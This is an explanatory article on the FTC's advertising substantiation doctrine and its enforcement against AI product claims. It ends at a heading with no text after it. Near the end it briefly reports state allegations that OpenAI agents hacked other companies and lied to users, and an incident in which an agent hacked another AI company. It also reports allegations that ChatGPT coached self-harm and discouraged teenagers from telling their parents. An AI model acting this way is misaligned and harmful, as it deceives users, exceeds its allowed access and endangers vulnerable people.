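# The FTC's Advertising Substantiation Doctrine and Claims About AI

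## The rule that a company must have evidence before it makes a claim

The advertising substantiation doctrine in US consumer-protection law requires a company to have evidence for any objective claim about its product before it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices most US advertising, enforces the doctrine under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Lawyers call the evidence a company has when it makes a claim its "substantiation", and the amount and kind of evidence the law requires a "reasonable basis". The FTC has applied the doctrine to claims about painkillers, gasoline, brakes and fruit juice, and in recent years to claims about AI products.

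### Pfizer and the sunburn remedy

The doctrine dates from July 1972. Pfizer's ads for Un-Burn, a nonprescription product, told consumers that it anesthetized the nerves in sunburned skin and so stopped the pain. Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc*, a case brief for law students, recounts that the FTC's lawyers argued that Pfizer lacked a scientific basis for the claim and that the ads misleadingly implied scientific support. The lawyers did not try to prove that Un-Burn failed to work. Pfizer's defense relied chiefly on existing medical knowledge about the active ingredients, not on controlled trials of Un-Burn.

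The commissioners, who sit as judges in the agency's own administrative cases, held that an advertiser violates Section 5 if it makes a factual claim for a product without a reasonable basis, even if the claim is true. Their reasoning was largely economic. A shopper can't test whether a lotion numbs nerves, but the manufacturer can, and one round of testing by the manufacturer costs society far less than separate tests by every buyer. They considered an unsupported claim unfair because it makes customers carry a risk that the company could have removed.

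Although the Pfizer case established the doctrine, the Commission dismissed the complaint and issued no order. The government's lawyers had not proved that the company lacked a reasonable basis for its claims.

### From unfairness to deception

Also in 1972, in a case against the tire maker Firestone, the Commission applied a second theory, that a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. Later cases usually explained the rule this way. In a footnote to its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) reasoned that most ads that make an objective claim also imply that the company has grounds for it. If the company has none, the ad gives buyers a false impression even if the claim itself is true.

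The letter, from which two commissioners dissented, is still the standard account of deception. Under it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

An express claim states its meaning directly. An implied claim is one that reasonable consumers take from an ad even though the ad does not state it. The Commission identifies implied claims by reading the ad as a whole. For example, a Listerine label put the phrase "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a reference to colds and sore throats, and the Commission concluded that the label implied Listerine would prevent and cure colds. If reading the ad does not settle what it implies, the Commission uses consumer surveys or expert testimony.

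An ad is misleading if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A misunderstanding by only a few people is not enough, so a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people believe it comes from Denmark. The FTC also considers the audience, judging a drug ad aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many reasonable people read only the headline.

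The Commission presumes that express claims are material, because companies do not usually pay to make claims that consumers do not care about. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller meant to make and of claims that significantly involve health or safety. In *Firestone*, it had asked for "scrupulous accuracy" about safety.

Puffery, meaning vague or subjective praise that consumers are not expected to take as fact, needs no substantiation. The FTC generally does not pursue claims about taste or feel, or obvious exaggeration. But grand wording is not always puffery. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The Commission answered that, alongside the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to believe that the antenna really was superior. The FTC can also act against opinions, for instance when the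 speaker does not honestly hold them or misstates their basis, and it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact.

### The 1984 Policy Statement

A year later the FTC (1984) issued a second policy statement, this one on substantiation. In it, the Commission reaffirmed that a company must have and rely on a reasonable basis for its claims, and treated failure to do so as both unfair and deceptive. The Commission reasoned that consumers would rely less on a claim if they knew the company had no good grounds for believing it.

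A company must have evidence for both the express and implied claims in an ad before the ad runs. The Commission conceded that firms are unlikely to have evidence for a claim they do not think they are making, but it still expects them to foresee how a reasonable person will read the ad.

The next step is to ask whether the ad states or implies a level of proof. If a company uses a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", it must have at least the proof it advertises. Lawyers call this kind of claim an establishment claim. An efficacy claim is a promise that the product works, with no suggestion that anyone has proved it.

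If the ad refers to no level of proof, and nothing else shows what consumers would expect, the Commission sets the required level case by case. It named six factors, each of which can push the bar up or down:

- **Type of claim.** A promise about health or safety calls for more than a claim that the buyer can check at a glance.
- **Type of product.** A medicine calls for more care than a shirt.
- **Consequences of a false claim.** The buyer of a useless product may lose a few dollars, or may put off treatment for a serious illness.
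- **Benefits of a true claim.** Where a true claim would help many people, too high a bar does harm by keeping it from them.
- **Cost of substantiation.** A company has little excuse for skipping a cheap and decisive test.
- **Expert opinion.** The Commission asks how much evidence specialists in the field would consider reasonable.

The Commission did not say how much weight each factor carries. It did say that the inquiry resembles an unfairness analysis, so the doctrine still requires weighing costs and benefits, as in *Pfizer*, although lawyers now mostly explain it in terms of deception.

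*Advertising Substantiation Principles*, a set of FTC training slides, shows how the evidence a company needs depends on the claim. Its examples are three claims about an imaginary laptop: it comes in four colors, it weighs ten ounces less than a rival, and it downloads web pages 57% faster. Looking at the laptops is enough to check the first claim and weighing them is enough for the second, but the third needs a proper speed test. According to the slides, health and safety claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence, which means tests or studies that qualified people have done objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Customer anecdotes, magazine articles, the manufacturer's own sales material and a low return rate do not count.

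Even a real experiment may not be enough to support a claim. The slides describe a hypothetical anti-cancer supplement whose maker relies on a study of 40 parrots. Half were injected with the active herb and half with tap water, and those given the herb had fewer tumors. The trainees have to ask whether parrots are similar enough to people, whether an injected herb acts like a swallowed one, whether the dose matches the product's, and whether 20 birds per group is enough.

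If a company had no basis for a claim when it ran an ad, later evidence cannot make up for that. The FTC may still choose to consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether apparent gaps in the earlier evidence matter in practice, and whether an order is needed and how broad it should be. The truth of a claim is therefore not a legal defense, though the Commission has said that a complaint is often inappropriate when later evidence proves the claim true. These limits apply only when the FTC charges that a claim lacked substantiation. When it charges that a claim is false, evidence from any date is admissible.

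The statement also ended the publicized "rounds" the agency had run since 1971, in which it demanded evidence from many firms in an industry at once. The agency had found these costly and of little use. It would instead ask companies individually and in private, by informal letter or by civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, answers or testimony. The public therefore seldom learns of a substantiation inquiry while it is under way.

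### How much proof: Aspercreme and pomegranate juice

The Commission attached the 1984 statement to its decision against Thompson Medical, the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief rub that contained no aspirin. The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984) required an explicit disclaimer about aspirin in television and radio ads. More importantly, the Commission applied the six factors and required two well-controlled clinical tests before the company could say that the rub relieved minor arthritis pain. Pain is subjective, which makes careful controls especially important, and panels at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a second trial of any painkiller to replicate the first. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed in 1986.

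The same court returned to the subject in January 2015, when Judge Srinivasan (2015) wrote for a three-judge panel in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. POM, a seller of pomegranate juice and supplements, and its owners had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies, but the problem was how the company used them.

For heart disease, POM advertised a 30% fall in arterial plaque, based on a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. Two larger trials also sponsored by POM, with 73 and 289 patients, randomly assigned people to juice or placebo and found no significant difference. After both trials had finished, POM ran a $1 million campaign on the 30% figure without mentioning either. For prostate cancer, it cited a study with no control group, in which every patient had already received treatment that commonly produces the same improvement by itself.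 For erectile dysfunction, it reported a one-question survey that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058) and left out the validated questionnaire from the same trial, which showed no significant effect (p = 0.72).

The Commission found that 36 ads claimed that the products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of these diseases, and that 34 of them also claimed clinical proof. Srinivasan set out the test for such establishment claims. A company that names a specific kind of proof must have that proof, while a company that makes a less specific claim, such as "medically proven", must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. Experts had testified that this field required at least one randomized, controlled trial in people, and the court upheld the finding. Some ads called the results "promising", "initial" or "preliminary", but this did not help POM. The Commission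 thought that a word like "promising" presents a study favorably instead of warning the reader about it.

POM objected that such trials are too expensive for a food company. The court replied that POM had chosen its own claims. A company that cannot afford a trial may still describe weaker evidence if it effectively discloses that evidence's limits. The court also did not accept that the Commission had invented a new rule. *Pfizer* had already stated that a company relying only on a test should have one that is adequate and well controlled.

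The First Amendment did not protect POM's past ads, because misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, but it did limit the Commission's order. The order governed future speech, so the government had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its interest in preventing deception. The Commission had required two randomized trials before any claim to treat or prevent any disease, and the court reduced this to one. The Commission's own experts had asked for two trials only for the heart claims, and requiring two in every case would stop a company from making a claim supported by a single excellent trial and a body of other research. The court left the FTC free to require two trials where it can justify them.

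### Does the FTC ask for too much?

Industry lawyers had worried about the two-trial requirement before the D.C. Circuit struck it down. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) reported that recent orders required two double-blind, placebo-controlled studies for certain health claims about foods, and asked whether the agency had quietly raised its standard. WLF (2015), a critic of the agency, read the ruling as a warning that courts may resist any demand for randomized trials to support general health and nutrition claims, as opposed to claims about specific diseases. They worry that a strict standard stops true claims along with false ones, so consumers never hear of products that would have helped them. The court gave this harm to consumers as a reason for its decision.

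Public Citizen, a consumer group that filed a brief supporting the FTC, replied that the agency's approach lets companies rely on developing science while protecting people from misleading disease claims. The facts of *POM* support that view, since the company's own larger trials contradicted its ads. But letting companies make more modest claims, the standard answer to the critics, does not fully solve the problem. The court observed that, under the order, an adequate qualification would apparently have to say that the evidence was inconclusive or that more research was necessary. A company with one first-rate trial would then have to understate its evidence, which also misleads people. The criticism is therefore persuasive against a fixed number of required trials, but much weaker against the six-factor method, which already considers the benefits of a true claim and the cost of proving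 it.

### Who must prove what

The FTC must prove what the ad conveyed to reasonable consumers, that the company's evidence was inadequate, and that the claim was material. The company must produce whatever evidence it relied on. The FTC does not have to prove that the claim was false or, as Fair (2019) notes in an outline of advertising law, that anyone was actually injured. When it seeks only an order, it also does not have to prove that the company knew the claim was misleading. POM's former president was personally liable even though, by his own account, someone else had the final say on the ads.

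The government sometimes loses on these points. The Ninth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984) lists the Commission's findings on ads for Bayer aspirin. On one charge, about a study of the aspirin's overall quality, the Commission held that its own lawyers had not met their burden of proof. On another, it found that the ads had not claimed that Bayer relieves nervous tension. The agency has an advantage on appeal, because a court upholds the Commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, even where the court might have weighed the experts' testimony differently.

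### What the FTC can obtain

The basic remedy is an order to stop, which can cover much more than the ads in dispute. The order against POM covered any disease and any food, drug or dietary supplement, although the case concerned three diseases. Many companies instead settle, usually without admitting that they broke the law, and accept a consent order that binds their future conduct. A company that later violates a final order faces civil penalties.

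The FTC has a much harder time getting money for a first offense. For decades it went to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and asked judges to make companies repay customers or give up their gains. The Supreme Court ended that practice in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Crowell & Moring's *Health Product Advertisers Beware* explains that the agency can still use Section 13(b) to obtain an injunction, but not equitable monetary relief. The FTC can still seek money under Section 19 of the Act, but that route is slower. It generally has to win an administrative order first and then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

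The agency looked for another way and found an old, little-used power. It may seek civil penalties from a company that engages in a practice knowing that the Commission has already held it unlawful in a litigated case. To establish that knowledge, the agency sends out a notice of penalty offenses. In April 2023 the FTC (2023) announced that it was sending one on substantiation to about 670 marketers of over-the-counter drugs, homeopathic products, supplements and functional foods. The notice names five practices:

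- making an objective product claim without a reasonable basis of competent and reliable evidence
- making a health or safety claim without competent and reliable scientific evidence
- claiming to cure, mitigate or treat a serious disease without at least one well-controlled human clinical trial
- misrepresenting the level or type of substantiation
- misrepresenting that science has proved a claim

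The first recipients all sold health products or seemed likely to make health claims, but the notice applies to any marketer who makes claims about how well a product works. The FTC bases the notice on thirteen litigated decisions, including *Thompson Medical*, *POM* and cases about gasoline and brakes. The list omits *Pfizer*, as one would expect, since that case ended without an order.

The maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation when the notices went out. It has been $53,088 since January 17, 2025, and that figure covers the penalty-offense power, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The maximum did not increase for 2026 because a lapse in government funding left the White House budget office without the October 2025 price data it needed, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for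 2026*.

The notice's legal force is open to doubt. The trade association for nonprescription medicines argued in CHPA's *Petition for withdrawal of notice of penalty offenses* (2023) that the notice imposes an unlawful standard of proof. The Commission had split 3 to 1, and Wilson (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, thought penalties a poor fit for disputes in which a company relied on real studies and experts disagree about them. To prove knowledge, the FTC must show that the company's conduct was sufficiently similar to the conduct in the old cases, and she argued that this is hard when each case depends on its own evidence. She expected few penalties. Kelley Drye's *FTC Sends Penalty Offense Notices to Nearly 700 Companies* added that, as of April 2023, the agency had not yet defended its reading of this power in court.

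## Cases about what AI products can do

FTC staff warned companies about AI marketing in a blog post, "Keep your AI claims in check", on February 27, 2023. Michael Atleson, a lawyer in the agency's Division of Advertising Practices, wrote the post, according to Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*. Earlier FTC guidance on AI had focused on biased or discriminatory tools, and Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* (2023) notes that the new post added a demand that AI tools work as advertised. Vega Economics (2023) lists the post's four questions for advertisers: whether they overstate the product's abilities, whether they claim that it outperforms products without AI, whether they know its risks, and whether it contains any AI.

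Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* explains that AI claims should be accurate and supported, and that companies should disclose any material limitations.

A staff post does not have the force of law, so the FTC cannot sue a company for ignoring one. The duty to substantiate claims comes from Section 5, and the post's questions mostly apply the existing doctrine to a new kind of product. One difficulty, which Vega Economics pointed out, is that developers keep updating AI systems, so a claim that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate.

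### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five actions under the name Operation AI Comply. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

Three of the five cases concerned promised income from online stores. Ascend Ecom charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open storefronts on sites such as Amazon, and told them its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month. The FTC put customers' losses at $25 million or more, and losses from a similar business, FBA Machine, at more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold ready-made stores for as much as $35,000 and advertised earnings of $10,000 a month, allegedly without evidence. All three companies used AI mainly to make their earnings claims believable, and the FTC challenged those claims. Federal courts temporarily halted the businesses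 and put them under receivers, but these interim orders were not final rulings that the companies had deceived anyone.

The remaining two actions were against DoNotPay, which sold an "AI lawyer", and Rytr, which sold a writing tool.

### DoNotPay

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.*, quotes ads promising that users could sue anyone "at the press of a button" and get an "ironclad" demand letter. The company's website also displayed praise that it credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

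The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's ads made a factual claim that its service operates like a human lawyer. The phrase "robot lawyer" might pass as puffery on its own, but the FTC read it together with the detailed promises around it. On this reading, DoNotPay was promising to apply the relevant law to each customer's facts and to use legal knowledge to avoid problems with filing deadlines, compensation limits and jurisdiction.

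The product allegedly did much less. A user who wanted to sue over an assault had to supply only a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then asked for further questions or concerns and gave the same irrelevant reply whatever the user typed. Finally, it produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly.

According to the complaint, DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features operated like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice most of those features produced, and the company had not hired or retained any lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and nobody had trained any of its components on a comprehensive and current body of US law. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California to drop the "robot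 lawyer" line, but the line was still in the company's app-store listings in November 2023.

The FTC approved the final settlement by a 5-0 vote in January 2025. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations and agreed to pay $193,000. The *AMG* decision does not prevent the FTC from obtaining a payment that a company agrees to make.

Under the FTC's final order, which lasts 20 years, DoNotPay may say that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. This requirement covers any internet product from the company that purports to provide professional services, including accounting and medicine. For some claims, such as those about saving customers legal fees, the order only forbids misrepresentation. The company must also keep any tests and complaints that contradict its claims.

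DoNotPay had to email a notice to people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. When the FTC announced the settlement, it described the notice as a warning about the limitations of the legal features. The notice in the final order is milder. It tells subscribers that the FTC says DoNotPay lacked sufficient proof for its claims, and that the company has stopped making them. It does not suggest that they have a lawyer check any letter or contract the service wrote for them.

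### Evolv's weapons scanners

DoNotPay had no test results to compare with its ads. In three other cases there was some measurement of how well the product worked.

More than 800 US schools use AI-powered security scanners sold by Evolv Technologies. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

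The FTC's evidence included failures in schools. In October 2022, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing there. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, double the earlier rate according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 but told customers that the setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

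A single missed knife disproves a claim to detect all weapons, but a few incidents are not enough to determine how often the scanners miss one. The incidents also show a trade-off common to such detectors, in which a setting that catches more knives also flags more laptops and water bottles. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes the complaint's charge that Evolv implied "falsely or without adequate substantiation" that customers could avoid such trade-offs. To support a claim about both weapons and false alarms, a company needs results for both at the same setting.

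The proposed order prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' detection ability, false alarm rates, speed, labor costs or test results. It also lets certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, which usually ran for several years. The FTC described the settlement as a ban on unsupported claims, but the terms it announced did not specify a test Evolv must run or an error rate it must achieve.

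### IntelliVision's face recognition

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised face-recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". During that time it submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests such software and publishes the results. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*, NIST's results showed that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth.

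IntelliVision also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. As of December 19, 2023, its algorithms were not in the top 100 on NIST's measure of how often software fails to match two images of the same person (the false non-match rate). The company also claimed to train its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

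The dispute over bias was less simple because people disagree about what the word means. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners and later the FTC's chairman, supported the case but refused to endorse a definition. He observed in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that "bias" might also refer to the developers' intentions, or to how carefully they avoided artificial disparities. IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so it had to substantiate every reasonable one. One reasonable meaning was that error rates were equal across sex and race, and the software's were not.

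This applies the FTC's rule on ads with more than one reasonable meaning and gives companies a strong reason to define their terms. A claim that error rates differ by no more than a stated amount between named groups needs one well-designed test, while a claim of "zero bias" may need several tests and can fail any of them.

The FTC finalized the IntelliVision order in January 2025. Quartz reported that the settlement would bar the company from making claims about its technology without "competent and reliable" testing.

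### Workado and the wrong kind of test

Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that figure came from a test of a different task.

Students in Norway developed the AI model behind Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it to recognize machine-written academic text, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and sold it mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It also claimed that the tool worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had not trained the model on text from any of them.

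The students tested their model on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado used the academic result and ran no tests of its own. For non-academic text, the students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%. The model correctly identified only 53.2% of AI-written text.

The first figure is the share of all texts, human and AI, that the model classified correctly, and the second is the share of AI-written texts that it caught. In April 2025 the FTC said the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, but the complaint does not allege that. The complaint's comparison to a coin toss is fair for catching AI text, but it leaves out how the model handled human writing. The model's overall accuracy of 74.5% was well above the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss. Workado's claim was still far above every relevant figure.

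An accuracy figure describes how a model performed on a particular set of examples. A model learns whatever patterns separate the two groups in its training data. Patterns that distinguish a scientist's abstract from ChatGPT's version may be absent from blog posts, or may appear in both human and AI posts. Testing the model on abstracts left out of its training data cannot reveal this problem. The FTC's hypothetical parrot study has the same weakness when used as evidence about people. A company can rely on someone else's test, but it needs a reason to think the test resembles how its customers use the product.

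The FTC's final order, issued on August 21, 2025, turns this reasoning into duties. For any claim about how well its products detect AI content, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence, and scientific evidence where experts would consider that appropriate. It must keep records of:

- where the test data came from and how much of it was in each category
- how the processing of the test data matched or differed from that of the training data
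- what it did to prevent overlap between the two
- why the test data suits the product's expected uses

Workado must have this evidence each time it repeats a claim, and the evidence must be sufficiently timely. The DoNotPay order has no equivalent wording on timeliness. The timeliness requirement is useful for a detector because a test against ChatGPT in 2023 is weak evidence of how well the tool recognizes text from later models.

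Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for mandatory independent testing. The Commission declined, reasoning that the duty to have sufficient evidence already addressed the problem. Workado may therefore test its own product, provided that qualified people do so objectively.

The public will not necessarily see that evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty for Workado to post a statement on its website about the evidence for its claims. The final order contains no such duty, although its text still refers to such a provision by title. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement but did not have to pay anything.

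### Rytr and the supply of fake reviews

The Rytr case from Operation AI Comply concerned a product's output, not an unsupported claim. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate testimonials and reviews. Given a few generic words, it allegedly wrote detailed reviews containing specific facts the user had not supplied. Some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving subscribers the means to deceive other people, and with unfairly offering a service likely to fill the market with fake reviews. It did not accuse the company of exaggerating what the tool could do, so a reasonable basis for Rytr's own ads would have been no defense. The proposed order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

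The Commission approved the Rytr case 3-2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. They objected to holding the maker of a tool with lawful uses responsible for what some customers might do with it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the Commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the FTC Act's legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

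### Enforcement after the change of administration

After the change of administration, the Commission continued to bring cases over claims about what AI products can do. It announced the Workado case three months into the new administration and finalized it under Ferguson. In August 2025 it also sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, over promises about earnings and refunds.

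In 2023, Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and marketing company, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick out likely buyers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI," its website read. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It also alleges that customers who paid to reach people near their business received names from across the country, only a fraction of them local.

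Cox had also said that consumers agreed to the listening by accepting the terms of service for their apps and devices. The FTC said that accepting those terms was not consent, and that the product would have violated Section 5 even if it had worked as advertised.

The Commission finalized orders against Cox and two partner firms on August 26, 2026, by a 2-0 vote. Cox must pay $880,000, and MindSift and 1010 Digital Works must pay $25,000 each. The FTC intends the total of $930,000 for Cox's customers. The orders prohibit misrepresentations about the companies' marketing services, voice data, consent and geographic targeting.

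PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) interprets the orders as requiring the companies to substantiate future claims on those subjects, which goes further than the terms it lists. Those terms require the companies to keep the material they rely on and any evidence that contradicts their claims, but do not include the explicit evidence standard found in the Workado order.

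The FTC also charged MindSift and 1010 Digital Works with giving Cox the means to deceive its customers, a theory similar to the one in Rytr. These firms allegedly provided misleading sales pitches and marketing materials, whereas Rytr provided software and its subscribers decided what to publish. The Ferguson Commission therefore still pursues suppliers of deceptive marketing, even though it rejected the case against Rytr.

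### False claims and unsupported claims

The complaints distinguish between claims that the FTC says were false and claims that it says were either false or unsubstantiated. Four of the administrative cases divide as follows:

| Company | Alleged to be false | Alleged to be false or unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It can find legal violations on a website from an email address alone; a subscription includes certain features | It operates like a human lawyer |
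| IntelliVision | Its accuracy is among the highest on the market; it trained on millions of faces | It has no racial or gender bias; photos and videos cannot fool it |
| Workado | None | It detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy |
| Cox Media Group | It uses voice data, with consent, to reach local customers | None |

To challenge a claim in the middle column successfully, the FTC would have to show that it was untrue or misleading. For a claim in the right-hand column, the FTC could also win by showing that the company lacked a reasonable basis when it made the claim. This second route is especially useful when nobody has tested the product properly. The FTC did not have to compare DoNotPay's performance with a lawyer's, because it could point out that DoNotPay had not made that comparison. It did not need this argument against Cox, because the alleged deception there was about what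 the service was rather than how well it performed.

These remain allegations. The companies settled, so no judge decided whether "robot lawyer" was puffery, whether unequal error rates amount to bias, or how closely a test must match a product's actual use. The settlements show what the FTC is willing to charge and what some companies will accept, but they do not bind other companies or courts.

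A company contesting an FTC case might also challenge the agency's procedure. PPC Land reported that in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the FTC's in-house order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and questioned the agency's use of internal proceedings to decide deceptive-advertising claims. That objection probably doesn't apply to negotiated settlements, but the FTC may have to take more contested cases to federal court.

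## Investigations and lawsuits over what AI companies say about safety

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned promises that a product works. AI companies also make safety claims, meaning public statements that a model is safe, that the company has tested it for danger, or that stated safeguards protect users. The FTC has demanded documents about such statements in two investigations, and nine states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly over what it told people about safety.

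### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The 20-page document covered the company's handling of personal data and the risks its products posed to consumers, including damage to their reputations. The FTC asked what OpenAI had done about the false statements ChatGPT sometimes generates about real people. It also asked for OpenAI's advertising and its public statements about the accuracy, limits and risks of its products.

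The FTC could use those documents to compare OpenAI's claims with what the company knew when it made them, as it does in a substantiation inquiry. But the demand was much broader, and a request for ads does not mean the agency thought they lacked support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the demand had leaked. He said the company would work with the FTC and was confident it followed the law.

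The FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry. The agency can drop an investigation without telling the public, so we can infer little from its silence.

A later FTC chatbot inquiry focused on children. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies to report on their safety practices, data handling and ways of making money, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law.

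### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, the first such suit by a state. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, and that it falsely assured users that the product was safe. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists harms that include dangerous medical advice, help with planning killings and instructions to children considering suicide.

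Florida alleges that OpenAI made false assurances about safety and hid evidence of danger. This is a more serious accusation than a lack-of-substantiation charge, which would be that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe without enough evidence. The state also has more to prove, including that the warnings existed and that OpenAI's public assurances contradicted them.

The attorney general's announcement does not quote those assurances, but their wording will matter. A statement that ChatGPT is safe could mean that it never causes serious harm, that it rarely does, or that OpenAI takes reasonable care. A statement that OpenAI tested the model for a particular danger is much easier to check.

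Florida is seeking damages and a court order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and other protections. It also claims that ChatGPT's marketing and distribution are a public nuisance and that OpenAI breached a duty of care to consumers. Those two claims may not require proof of a misleading statement. Florida prosecutors are also conducting a criminal investigation, which they opened after reviewing the ChatGPT logs of the gunman in a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

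### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts under state consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

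The states also allege that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked other companies and lied to users. Idaho accuses OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

The states' allegation closest to the substantiation doctrine is that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. A company that tells customers it has tested a product adequately comes close to making an establishment claim, because it is describing its own evidence. A state could try to disprove the claim by showing that OpenAI skipped tests, ran poor ones or ignored the results. As reported, however, the states allege that OpenAI created a false impression, not that it lacked a reasonable basis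 for what it said.

OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said ChatGPT is for people 13 and older, that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission, and that its version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. On the rogue agents, the company said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident in which one of its agents hacked another AI company. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

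Some of these answers are also safety claims. OpenAI released the teen version in August 2026, and Fortune noted that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. Newer safeguards may affect what a court orders for the future, but they can't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were true. The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the teen protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

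As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of the nine suits. State suits can still have large consequences. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures. The deal ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state.

### How state consumer law differs

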